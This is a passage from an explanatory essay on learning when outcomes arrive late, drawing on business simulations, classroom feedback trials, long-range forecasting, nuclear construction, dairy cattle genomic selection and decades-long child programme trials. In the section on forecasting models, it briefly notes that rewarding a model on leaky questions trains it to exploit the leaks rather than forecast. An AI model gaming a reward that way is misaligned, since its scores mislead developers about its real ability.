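The 2009 article reports that all four rules reliably find the best split if the manager estimates the delay correctly. The conference version reported worse results for the simpler rules. Under the correlation rule, each additional period of true delay lowered performance by another 1.65 points, whatever the error in the manager's estimate. The results she sees show how she should have changed the split several months ago, but she has changed it since then. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*,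 a 2008 article by Rahmandad, finds that the complexity of the learning problem grows exponentially with the delay. For example, if a manager picks one of three actions each month and the result depends on the last 12 choices, more than half a million different histories could have produced it.

### Delays in a simulated firm

People may be cleverer, or at least more suspicious, than these rules imply. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) had participants run a simulated service firm in two experiments. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, which appears to be an early report of the first experiment, describes the set-up. Participants decided how much to pay staff and how to organise their work. Two combinations did well: the "Low Road" of low pay and simple, standardised jobs, and the "High Road"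 of high pay and skilled, complex jobs. The High Road was eventually 50 per cent more profitable, but a firm that moved towards it lost money before it gained.

The researchers recruited 859 people online and kept the 249 who passed strict screening for attention and understanding and completed the task attentively. They randomly assigned each person to short or long delays, and to results with or without noise. Everyone ran the firm four times for 24 simulated quarters, then chose a final strategy and earned more if it did well in the long run.

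Long delays pushed the final choices towards the Low Road on both decisions and lowered the performance of the chosen strategies by 3,448 on the simulation's scale, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1,500 to 5,400. Noise lowered performance by 1,603 when delays were short and had no clear effect when they were long. Delay, noise and the participants' backgrounds together accounted for only 7 per cent of the differences in performance.

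Rahmandad and Gary also compared experienced managers with the general public. Longer delays led both groups to favour strategies with quick returns. Delay and uncertainty also made people more likely to stay with the strategy they first believed in. Managers trusted their initial beliefs more, so they did worse than the public when those beliefs were wrong about the simulated firm. If the beliefs had been right, holding on to them could have helped. Relying on experience is reasonable when evidence is slow and unclear, but its value depends on where the experience came from.

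Rahmandad and Gary suggest that delayed results could make organisations more alike, because people with similar training fall back on similar beliefs. That would leave fewer differences between organisations for competition to select from.

### Two results from one action

Someone who chooses the Low Road might simply dislike waiting. Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026), in *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, designed a task that separates impatience from faulty learning. Participants chose repeatedly between pairs of coloured rectangles or patterned discs. Each option earned points in two parts, one shown right after the choice and the other shown one choice later, a matter of seconds. Both parts counted equally, and participants received all their money at the end, so nobody gained by preferring the early part.

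In the first study, the 87 people in the analysis gave early points 2.4 times the weight of late ones on average. In the second, with 90 people and a different display, the average was 1.4. A weighting of 2.4 can lead someone to pick the worse option. For example, one option might be worth about 8 points now and 4 later, and another 5 now and 9 later, with small random additions to each part. A person with that weighting values the first option at 23.2 and the second at 21, and so picks the first, even though the second is worth two points more in total.

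In the first study, participants chose correctly 88 per cent of the time when the better option also had the larger early part, but only 53 per cent of the time when it had the smaller one, barely better than chance. In the second study, the figures were 77 and 62 per cent. These figures exclude the first 21 of the 105 choices, when people knew little about any option. The bias grew as participants gained practice.

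Cotet and colleagues looked for other explanations of the bias. Eye-tracking showed that people looked only slightly longer at the early points, and those who looked longest were not consistently the most biased. To test whether people learn best from results that feel like their own doing, the researchers had 57 others watch somebody else's first 63 choices before making any themselves. These people still gave the early points about 1.8 times as much weight as the late ones. After the main task, participants in two of the studies ranked the options, and their rankings followed the early points more closely than the late ones. Much of the error therefore seems to have arisen in learning, although the researchers' models could not explain why it kept growing. A model with no bias best described about a third of participants.

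In everyday life, a late result often arrives while a person is busy with something else. *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses* (Hirata, Sato and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that reproduces this situation with three kinds of choice. When participants chose between A and B, choosing A brought an immediate reward. When they chose between C and D, neither brought an immediate reward, but choosing C led to one during a later choice between E and F, which itself had no effect on the reward. A participant who credits the reward to E or F draws a false conclusion from an accurate result. Participants' responses varied considerably.

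### Feedback that can wait a few days

Delay doesn't always harm learning. In *ManyClasses 1*, Fyfe, de Leeuw and colleagues (2021) ran the same experiment in 38 college classes on a range of subjects. Students received feedback on their assignments either immediately or after a few days, and the researchers compared their later results on class assessments. The estimated effect of the timing was 0.002, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.05. None of the 40 class and student characteristics that the researchers had listed in advance clearly changed this effect. There was weak evidence that late feedback is slightly better in some kinds of class, but the study included too few of those classes to be sure.

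The interval is narrow enough to rule out a large general effect in classes like these. But feedback on an assignment is unlike the feedback that the factory manager gets. The student knows which answer each mark refers to, and doesn't have to guess which of the past year's actions produced the result. Someone who knows the subject marks the work, and the marks are still correct a few days later. A student with weekly assignments also gets about as many corrections in a term with a few days' delay as without it, provided that the marks come back before the test.

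In laboratory tasks where people learn to sort pictures into categories, delaying feedback can impair learning even when the feedback effectively gives the right answer. *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (2025) reports experiments in which deferred feedback reduced learning, both when a stated rule could separate the categories and when people had to combine features intuitively. The pictures are designed to be hard to tell apart, and a learner who no longer remembers one clearly can't make much use of being told that it belonged in category A. Returning a marked essay avoids this problem because the student sees the question again along with the mark.

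Like the factory manager, an education ministry that learns in year 20 how its pupils turned out sees the result but not which decisions were right. It has to work out which of twenty years of lessons, family events and economic changes produced that result. Good records and a control group can partly solve this problem by linking actions to their outcomes.

### From seconds to decades

Experiments on this scale can show that people make a particular mistake even when the delay is short, the task is simple and they have dozens of attempts. Cotet's participants, for example, only had to add two small numbers. The experiments cannot measure how badly people learn from outcomes that take 20 years. The factor of 2.4 applies to one display of coloured rectangles and a delay of seconds, and there is no way to scale it up to a generation.

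In some ways, though, learning is harder in the laboratory than elsewhere, because participants work alone and quickly, with small sums at stake. An institution facing a 20-year delay can keep records and hire a statistician, which should help a great deal with forgetting and with the pull of early results. It helps much less with a wrong belief about the delay, since the regression rule does roughly what a statistician with perfect records would do, and it failed too.

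Laboratories also can't reproduce the generational change that slow outcomes usually involve, where one generation acts and another sees the result. *An experiment on the impacts of experiential investment advice* (Ridinger, Sundali and colleagues, 2026) came closer than most. Participants divided money between a safe asset and a risky one over 30 simulated years, and passed advice to the next group. The risky asset followed the actual changes in American share prices from 1921 to 1950 for the first group, 1951 to 1980 for the second and 1981 to 2010 for the third. Members of the second group who received negative advice put less into the risky asset than the first group had, and their allocations differed by 19 per cent from those of people who received positive advice.

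Advice of this kind gives the next group a result it would otherwise have had to wait for. But each group saw only one 30-year stretch of history. An investor who lived through the crash of 1929 and one who started in 1951 could give honest but conflicting advice, because each has a sample of one. Passing on the data behind the advice as well would let the next generation see how little evidence supports it.

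### When experience makes an expert

People who can't wait for an outcome can ask somebody experienced to predict it. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments from "wicked" ones to explain when experience improves such predictions. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines the terms by comparing the setting where a person acquires information with the setting where they apply it. The two settings match closely in a kind environment but not in a wicked one, for example because some outcomes are missing from the person's experience or because conditions have changed.

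Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes two of Hogarth's examples. A meteorologist forecasts rain and soon finds out whether it fell. An emergency room doctor treats patients and sends them on, often without hearing what became of them, so even a doctor with a lot of experience may have few completed feedback cycles.

A long delay tends to make a learning environment wicked even when nobody hides anything. A teacher who meets former pupils once they are forty will mostly meet those who stayed in town or chose to visit, and they are unlikely to be typical. What she learns from them about childhood applies to children who grew up 30 years ago. A study can avoid the unrepresentative sample by tracing every pupil, but its findings will still be about children who grew up decades ago.

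Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions under pressure, started from opposite views of expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that reliable intuition requires an environment with stable regularities, which provide cues worth learning, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. They added that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, since people can feel sure of themselves even in environments where they have learned nothing.

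They also described expertise as "fractionated", meaning that a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and unskilled at others. The teacher can tell within a minute that she has lost the class's attention, because she has made that judgment thousands of times and found out each time whether she was right. She has no comparable practice at predicting which nine-year-olds will be content at forty. She and the parents who ask her may not notice that her skill at reading a class doesn't extend to such predictions.

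Slow outcomes fail the second requirement almost by definition, and many also fail the first, so people can't train their intuition on the outcomes themselves. They can still use explicit reasoning, statistics, or knowledge of how the thing works, none of which requires having lived through hundreds of cases.

### Forecasts over 25 years

It is hard to find out how good long-range forecasts are. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, searched past forecasting exercises for predictions at least ten years ahead that he could score. His study, *How feasible is long range forecasting*, concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from them. Forecasters often wrote too vaguely for anyone to judge their accuracy, and rarely said how confident they were. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check. Open Philanthropy notes that a government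 agency that reliably measured something when the forecast was made may stop doing so before the forecast falls due.

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by writing questions with clear answers, asking for probabilities, and then waiting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring political predictions, did this in 1988 and again in 1997. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how the forecasts turned out over 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues carried out the final analyses in 2022 and 2023, so the earliest forecasters waited more than three decades for their full results.

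To give forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting well, the researchers asked about things that seldom change, such as whether a country would acquire nuclear weapons or its borders would shift. They asked for cumulative risks, meaning the probability that the event would happen at any time within 5, 10 or 25 years.

Forecasters can easily look accurate when events are rare. If five countries out of a hundred acquire a weapon over 25 years, someone who says "none will" is right about 95 of them, but the forecast isn't useful. A better test is whether specialists give higher probabilities than generalists do to the countries where the event later happens, and lower probabilities to the rest. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had shown no advantage in the shorter forecasts.

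So specialists have some skill at forecasting the distant future, depending on the subject. The difference plausibly arises because a weapons programme takes years and leaves traces, such as reactors and refusals to sign treaties, while borders can hold for decades and then change within months. If that is right, specialists succeed where the slow outcome has visible early stages.

The last finding is useful to anyone who can't wait 25 years, because a lack of skill at five years is a warning about longer forecasts on the same subject. The evidence is thin, however, because it rests on two sets of forecasts and two subjects, and the outcomes within a subject are linked. For example, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broke up into more than 20 states between 1988 and 1993, all following the collapse of communist rule. Forecasters would have done well or badly on many border questions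 at once, depending on whether they foresaw that collapse.

### Borrowing cycles from the past

An AI forecaster may not have to wait for results. Developers can give a language model a question whose answer is already known, together with news from before the event, and ask for a probability. They then compare that probability with what happened and adjust the model. This takes a few seconds for a question that took a human forecaster six months to learn from, and developers can repeat it with thousands of questions.

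The method works for short-range questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on resolved questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. The model was at least as accurate as o1, a leading OpenAI model of late 2024, and its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated training questions automatically from daily news, and their small model matched much larger commercial ones on events from May to August 2025.

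Past questions can test a model's forecasting ability only if the answers aren't already available to the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak. The simplest is that the training data covers the event, perhaps in a document dated after the data's official cutoff. Search tools can also leak answers. Developers can restrict a search to pages dated before the event, but website owners edit old pages without changing the date, and a search engine's ranking can reflect what later turned out to matter.

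The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a developer in 2026 collects questions that have already been settled, including whether a certain treaty will collapse before 2040. The treaty must have collapsed, because the answer could not be settled as "no" until 2040. A model can learn to answer "yes" to such questions without using any information about treaties.

Leaks do more harm in training than in a single test. A developer who rewards a model for accurate answers to leaky questions rewards it for finding the leaks, so its scores will improve while its forecasts of future events don't. Chandak and colleagues tried to prevent this by taking both the questions and the background reading from a fixed archive of news, with no live search. The surest check is to have the model forecast events that haven't happened yet, but then the developer has to wait for the outcomes.

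A fair test of 25-year forecasts needs a model trained on nothing from the past 25 years. Most models are trained on a great deal of text about how the twentieth century turned out, and telling one to pretend that it is 1988 doesn't remove that information. Historians have the same problem with hindsight. One remedy is to train a model only on old text, as the *History LLMs* project (Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues, 2025) does with several cut-off dates, the earliest of them 1913. The 1913 model can't have learned about either world war unless later text got into its training data, but it also has far less training data than a modern model.

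Even a perfectly sealed archive is limited by how much history there has been. The years from 1913 to 2026 contain only four 25-year periods that don't overlap. Each period includes many countries, companies and families, which serve as parallel trials, but a depression or a world war affects a large share of them together. The archive also records only what people tried. A model could learn from it how earlier school reforms turned out, and might apply that well to a new reform of a similar kind, but the archive has no direct evidence of how growing up with a newly invented technology affects people.

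## Industries and cattle breeding with short and long cycles

If having too few feedback cycles limits learning, industries that repeat their work quickly should improve faster than those that build slowly. Researchers usually test this by tracking costs.

### Learning curves

On a learning curve, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

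Here b sets the steepness, and the learning rate, or saving per doubling of total output, is 1 − 2^(−b). A b of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20 per cent. A product that cost $100 at first would cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten, a 1,024-fold increase in output. Solar panels have followed a curve of roughly this steepness since the 1970s.

The curve relates costs to output rather than to feedback cycles, and it doesn't show why costs fell. A panel maker may find better methods by trial and error, but it may also buy materials in bulk or borrow techniques from the computer chip industry. Cheaper panels also sell better, so falling costs raise output, just as rising output can lower costs. If costs fell by 20 per cent every three years for reasons unrelated to output, and output happened to double every three years, the data would fit a 20 per cent learning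 curve perfectly.

### Small units and large ones

In *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) call a technology "granular" if its units are small and cheap and it spreads by replication. "Lumpy" technologies have large, expensive units that tend to get larger. A gigawatt of generating capacity takes about one nuclear reactor or 2.5 million 400-watt solar panels, so the panel maker has far more chances to try something and see the result.

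Granular technologies tend to have steeper learning curves. *Demand technologies show high learning rates*, a chart from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, plots 41 technologies and shows higher learning rates for smaller units. It draws on Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan's *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (2020). But the chart and the comparisons by Wilson and colleagues relate learning only to size. Small units are usually also simpler, made in factories instead of on building sites, and more lightly regulated, and any of these differences could explain the pattern.

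Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, told the management scholar Rita McGrath in an interview that "every time you repeat, you have a learning cycle", and that faster cycles bring more learning. His *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) names modularity and speed as the keys to successful growth. His database covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that solar projects exceeded their budgets by 1 per cent on average and nuclear power projects by 120 per cent.

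Those figures compare costs with budgets, so they measure how accurately people predicted costs, which is only indirectly related to how much they learned. Short projects would also be safer even if their builders learned nothing from earlier ones, because they leave less time for disruptions such as pandemics. In an article for Oxford's Saïd Business School, Flyvbjerg puts the risk of a pandemic at 10 to 15 per cent during a typical long project and 3 per cent during one that takes three years, as Madrid's metro extensions did.

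### Fifty-eight French reactors

France's nuclear programme controls for some of these confounders. One state-owned utility, EDF, ordered reactors in standard series, managed their construction with its own engineers, and worked under stable regulation with little effective public opposition. In *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, Grubler (2012) calls it the most successful expansion of a complex, large-scale technology in the recent history of industrialised countries, but he finds that the reactors still became more expensive to build, even after adjusting for inflation.

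| Series | Reactors | Typical size (megawatts) | First construction start | Average months to build | Cost per kilowatt (1998 francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 1971 | 63 | 4,900 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 1974 | 65 | 5,500 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 1976 | 67 | 6,500 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,330 | 1977 | 78 | 6,900 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 1979 | 90 | 8,400 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 1984 | 126 | 11,000 to 13,300 |

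Going from one reactor to 58 is almost six doublings. If costs had fallen as fast with each doubling as they did for solar panels, the last French reactor would have cost about 27 per cent as much per kilowatt as the first. Grubler estimates that costs instead rose by a factor of 2.5 before the N4 series, and by nearly three when most of that series is included.

Unit size can't fully explain the rise in costs, since they rose by a third across the three 900-megawatt series. Grubler thinks safety rules also had little to do with it. Later designs were safer, but he attributes the design changes mainly to other motives. EDF wanted larger units, French manufacturers wanted more French components in what had begun as an American design, and the state's nuclear research agency wanted technological leadership. He thinks these changes lost the benefits of standardisation. Builders also stretched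 out their schedules after 1981 to keep skilled teams together when orders fell.

The dates also suggest that the programme had time for only about three successive designs that could each use finished results from the one before (CP0, then P4 from 1977, then N4 from 1984). An average reactor begun in 1971 was ready in 1976, when work had already started on CP1 and CP2. The 58 reactors therefore allowed about two full feedback cycles on the whole design. Crews could still learn from each other's unfinished work, since they could find a better way of pouring concrete before a whole plant was complete.

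Later evidence supports learning of that kind. Grubler had to infer the cost of individual reactors from the programme's yearly spending, but Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used construction costs that France's national audit office had since published. They found a smaller cost increase than earlier studies had, and evidence that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, also disputes in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that nuclear construction inherently gets worse with practice, noting that hardly any other activity does.

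The French record therefore fits the conclusion that builders of large things learn by repeating a design, and lose much of the benefit when they change it for reasons unrelated to the results. It doesn't show that they can't learn. Panel makers also change their designs, but they can test a change within weeks and drop it if it fails.

### The breeder's equation

Dairy cattle provide a better test, because breeders shortened the cycle within a single industry. A bull gives no milk, so breeders used to judge him by his daughters. They had to wait for him to mature and for his daughters to grow up, calve and begin producing milk before they could choose the best bulls to father the next generation.

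The breeder's equation gives the expected rate of improvement:

gain per year = (selection intensity × accuracy × genetic spread) ÷ generation interval

Selection intensity is how far the chosen parents are above the average candidate, in standard deviations. Accuracy is the correlation between an animal's predicted and true genetic merit. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for useless ones. Genetic spread is the standard deviation of true merit among the candidates. The generation interval is the average age of the parents when their offspring are born.

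The figures below are illustrative:

| | Waiting for daughters' records | Predicting merit early |
|---|---|---|
| Selection intensity | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Genetic spread | 500 kg of milk | 500 kg of milk |
| Generation interval | 6 years | 2.5 years |
| Gain per generation | 900 kg | 700 kg |
| Gain per year | 150 kg | 280 kg |

The less accurate method produces less gain per generation but nearly twice as much per year. Its accuracy could fall to 0.375 before it lost this yearly advantage.

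### Predicting merit from DNA

In January 2009 the United States released its first official genomic evaluations, which predict a calf's merit from its DNA. Wiggans and Carrillo (2022), in *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, describe the method:

1. Geneticists assemble a reference population of animals that have both DNA samples and performance records, their own or their daughters'.
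2. They read each animal's DNA at tens of thousands of marked positions and estimate how much each marker adds to or subtracts from a trait such as milk yield.
3. They read a calf's markers, add up the estimated effects, and combine the total with what they know from its pedigree.
4. Breeders select calves on this prediction and breed from them as soon as they mature.
5. When performance records for the new animals arrive, geneticists estimate the marker effects again.

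The fifth step is necessary because markers are usually near the genes that matter rather than the genes themselves. Each generation reshuffles DNA and separates some markers from those genes, so old estimates gradually lose accuracy.

The method lost less accuracy than the illustrative figures assume. The Canadian Dairy Network's *Average Gain in LPI and Pro$ Reliability Due to Genomics* (2016) gives the reliability, which is the square of accuracy, of predictions for Holsteins, the main dairy breed. For young animals with a proven father, reliability was 40 per cent from pedigree alone and 73 per cent with DNA, or accuracies of 0.63 and 0.85. For bulls with a first group of milking daughters, it was 83 per cent without DNA, an accuracy of 0.91. Predictions with DNA are more accurate than those from pedigree alone because full brothers have the same pedigree but inherit different halves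 of their parents' genes.

García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, measured the effect on American Holsteins over the first seven years. The average age of a bull's father when the bull was born fell from about seven years to less than 2.5, and that of his mother from about four years to nearly 2.5. Yearly genetic gain rose by 50 to 100 per cent for milk, fat and protein yield. This is close to what the equation predicts. The average age of both parents fell from about 5.5 years to 2.5, which would slightly more than double the yearly gain if accuracy and everything else stayed the same.

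The gain in fertility, lifespan and udder health had been close to zero, and it grew to three to four times its earlier size. Genes explain only a small share of the differences between cows in these traits, so a bull is hard to judge from a few daughters, and pooling records from many animals helps more.

Wiggans and Carrillo report a similar acceleration in net merit, an index that combines many traits into an estimate of a cow's lifetime profit. Among Holstein bulls entering service, it rose by an average of $13 a year from 2000 to 2004, $40 a year from 2005 to 2009 and $85 a year since 2011. The first jump came mostly before genomic selection, so genetic gain was already speeding up for other reasons. Cole, in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, attributes 67 per cent of the growth in protein production per cow since 2009 to genetics and the rest to management.

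French results show that a shorter cycle doesn't always bring a proportional gain. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, compared bulls born before and after the change:

| Breed | Generation interval divided by | Increase in yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 1.7 | 50% |
| Normande | 1.9 | 71% |
| Holstein | 2.0 | 33% |

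Halving the generation interval should have doubled the Holsteins' gain. The gain rose by only a third, so the product of intensity, accuracy and spread must have fallen by about a third. The exact size of that fall is uncertain because the comparison covers only four birth years after the change.

### Inbreeding, fertility and unrecorded traits

Dairy cows became less fertile long before genomic selection. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019), in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, describe an experiment at the University of Minnesota, which has kept one line of Holsteins without selection since 1964, alongside a line selected for milk under the same management. Over 40 years, average milk production in the national herd rose by 79 per cent, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms a year, but cows took about 30 days longer to conceive. The selected line at Minnesota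 followed both trends, while milk yield and fertility in the unselected line stayed the same, so management was not the main cause.

The decline in fertility was an unintended result of selecting for milk, and the United States had no genetic evaluation of fertility until 2003. By then, breeders had completed several generations of selection with accurate records of milk production. More cycles would not have prevented the decline as long as the evaluation left out fertility. Faster cycles would have caused it sooner, because a shorter generation interval speeds up side effects as well as intended gains.

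García-Ruiz and colleagues found that genomic selection helped to improve fertility in Holsteins once evaluations included it. Jerseys did not recover in the same way. Milk SA's *Changes in genetic trends in US dairy cattle*, a summary of a study of five breeds, reports that Jersey daughters' pregnancy rates have declined steadily since 1975.

Misztal and Lourenco (2024) argue in *Potential negative effects of genomic selection* that genomic selection can improve widely recorded fitness traits while those that few farms record deteriorate faster. Their evidence that problems with several secondary traits have increased comes only from unofficial reports, so the size of the effect is unknown.

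Inbreeding also predates genomic selection, but in Holsteins it has accelerated since. Doublet and colleagues measured it from long stretches of DNA that a bull had inherited in identical form from both parents. Among French Holsteins, the share of the genome in such stretches rose by 0.08 percentage points a year before genomic selection and 0.55 afterwards. Shorter generations explain only part of this. Pedigree records show that the increase in inbreeding per generation also roughly tripled, from 0.46 to 1.39 points, possibly because breeders relied heavily on a few elite bulls. The DNA measure showed no significant acceleration in the Montbéliarde or Normande, although their generations also became much shorter. In North America, *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that the same kind of measure rose from 12 per cent of the genome in 2011 to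 15 per cent in 2016.

Inbreeding harms a calf that inherits two copies of a damaging gene. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a famous bull born in 1962, passed on a mutation that caused hundreds of thousands of miscarriages among his descendants before geneticists identified it. DNA testing now helps breeders avoid mating two carriers, and Wiggans and Carrillo count 27 inherited conditions reported in the American evaluations.

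Breeders haven't run out of genetic variation yet. Cole and Null report in *Limits to selection in U.S. dairy cattle* that about seven generations of American Holsteins have passed since 2009. They calculate that an animal with the best existing version of every chromosome would have a genetic value for milk 2.6 times that of the best animal on record. However, *The long-term effects of genomic selection* simulated 50 generations and found large declines in accuracy, genetic variation and the rate of gain, though the gain remained higher than with selection on pedigree.

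### What carries over to people

The breeder's equation makes quick, imperfect measures look attractive for human outcomes too. Suppose an education ministry can judge programmes by an outcome after 20 years or by a test after five, and needs two more years to act on either. If the 20-year outcome lets it judge programmes with an accuracy of 0.9, the test needs an accuracy of only about 0.29 to produce the same improvement per year. These figures are again illustrative, and the comparison depends on the ministry having many programmes to choose from and being able to build on the best ones each time.

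The ministry also has to know how accurate its test is, which it can learn only from pupils whose adult outcomes are already known. Breeders could move to fast cycles because they already had this kind of information from decades of slow ones. Cole points out that milk recording in many Western countries goes back to the end of the 19th century, and that stored semen let geneticists read the DNA of bulls with well-established records.

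Even with this head start, breeders still need to collect late results. Cole recalls that when genomic selection began, many people asked whether farms could record less, and concludes that continued recording has proved essential. *Stochastic simulations to optimize genomic selection for laying hens* found that cutting the generation interval from 60 weeks to 30 reduced accuracy, and that predictions were worse for traits at 90 weeks of age than at 60. With a 30-week interval, three generations pass by the time a hen is 90 weeks old.

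Breeders also have a target that they can state in dollars, though they have to revise it as prices and definitions change. CDCB's *August 2026 Evaluation Recap* (2026), from the council that runs the American evaluations, reports that the average Holstein bull's score for daughter pregnancy rate rose by 1.22 points between April and August. The rise came largely from a change in how the calculation treats the time farmers choose to wait before breeding a cow again. A ministry has a harder task because people disagree about what a good adult life is and can't use prices to settle the question.

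A DNA test has another advantage over a school test, because nobody can raise a calf's score by training the calf. Selection does gradually weaken the link between DNA markers and merit. Teachers, however, can raise test scores by drilling pupils on the test, which may do nothing for the pupils' adult lives. Medicine has developed statistical conditions for deciding when an early measure can stand in for a late outcome, and a high correlation alone doesn't meet them.

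The way breeders handle expensive measurements may be easier to copy. Recording how much each cow eats is costly, so breeders record it for a small group and use the results to predict feed efficiency for every animal with a DNA sample. A ministry could likewise give all pupils the early test and follow only a sample from each cohort into adulthood to check the test's predictions.

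## Trials followed for decades, and early measures used in place of late outcomes

Dairy breeders can check a DNA prediction against milk records within a few years. Researchers who test programmes for children seldom get a comparable check, because most trials end long before the children grow up. A few teams have kept following the participants or traced them decades later, and some of their late results differ sharply from the early ones.

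### Counselling for boys in Massachusetts

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study was the first randomised experiment in criminology. Its founder, Richard Cabot, a professor of medicine and social ethics at Harvard, believed that a reliable adult friend could keep boys from poor districts out of crime. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, describe how the study tested this. Psychologists rated 650 boys aged 5 to 13 on 142 characteristics and matched them in pairs, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. From 1939 the counsellors visited about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to summer camp and advised their families. The other boys got no special help. Wartime shortages reduced the study to 253 pairs in 1942 and ended the programme in 1945.

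The first two follow-ups found no clear effect. By 1948, 96 boys with counsellors and 92 without had appeared in court. By 1956, when the participants were between 22 and 30, 107 of the counselled men and 95 of the others had a conviction for a serious crime.

Twenty years later the criminologist Joan McCord traced nearly all the men and found that the counselling had done harm. Among those who had committed a crime, the counselled men were more likely to have committed several. They also showed more signs of alcoholism and mental illness, held less prestigious jobs and more often died before the age of 35. Yet about two thirds of them felt the project had improved their lives, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995), and most had fond memories of their counsellors. The men couldn't know how their lives would have gone without counselling, and the only evidence about that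 comes from the matched boys.

Later work has made McCord's finding less certain. Her first analysis, published in 1978, did not compare the men pair by pair or check whether the 26 she had failed to find differed from the rest. She then traced more of the men, compared 241 pairs and reported harm again in 1981. But the boys without counsellors had looked slightly better at the start on 19 of 20 characteristics.

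By the end of 2017, at least 446 of the 506 men had died. In *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) compared the deaths in 235 pairs with complete records. Fifteen counselled men and 13 of the men paired with them had died before the age of 40. The relative risk was 1.15, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.55 to 2.43, so the result doesn't confirm the harm but can't rule out a doubling of the risk. Deaths were also only one part of McCord's case. In 2022, more than 80 years after the programme began, the team was still following up the men's criminal records, and nobody could say with confidence whether the programme had done harm.

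McCord came to suspect that the summer camps did harm, because troublesome boys spent unsupervised time together there and may have encouraged one another to misbehave. The evidence for this is limited, because counsellors chose which boys went and may have picked those already heading for trouble. If she was right, the programme could easily have dropped the camps. But she published the explanation in 1992, 47 years after the programme closed.

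### Preschool and small classes

Tennessee launched a state pre-kindergarten programme for four-year-olds in 2005. Each classroom had a licensed teacher, an aide, at most 20 children and an approved curriculum. Some sites had more applicants than places and admitted children at random. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) uses this random admission to compare children who were offered a place with those on the waiting list. The sample had 2,990 children, all from low-income families.

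Children in the programme were ahead at the end of the pre-kindergarten year, as ParentData's *Does Pre-K Really Hurt Future Test Scores?* recounts, so a team that stopped measuring then would have recommended it. *A Randomized Control Trial of a Statewide Voluntary Prekindergarten Program* reports that the lead had largely gone by kindergarten, and that by third grade these children were doing worse on some measures. Durkin and colleagues found that the children offered places had lower scores on state tests from third to sixth grade, with the widest gap in sixth grade, at about age 12. These children also had more disciplinary offences and worse attendance, and received more special education.

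The trial compared Tennessee's pre-K programme with whatever families found instead, including other preschools. Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* reports that a third of the comparison group went to other programmes, such as federal Head Start classes or private preschools. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, adds that an earlier evaluation had rated 85 per cent of the state classrooms it studied below "good". The trial therefore shows that Tennessee's programme, as it then ran, did worse than this mix of alternatives. The trial's early findings contributed to a 2016 law meant to raise quality, 11 years after the programme's launch. The sixth-grade results, published in 2022, cover children who attended before that law.

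In Boston, by contrast, early test scores understated the later benefits. Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters (2023), in *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston*, used the city's admission lotteries to study more than 4,000 applicants. Public preschool had no detectable effect on their state test scores. But it made them more likely to finish high school and take the SAT, a college entrance exam, and raised the share who went straight on to college by about eight percentage points. It also reduced juvenile incarceration and disciplinary trouble in high school. Pathak told MIT News that such behaviour is relevant to whether someone goes to college, so preschool may have changed habits that the state tests did not measure.

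If behaviour does carry the effect into adult life, the Tennessee children should do worse as adults too, because their disciplinary records worsened along with their scores. The researchers have since extended the study through high school in a project listed by the US Department of Education's research arm, IES, though the pandemic disrupted those years.

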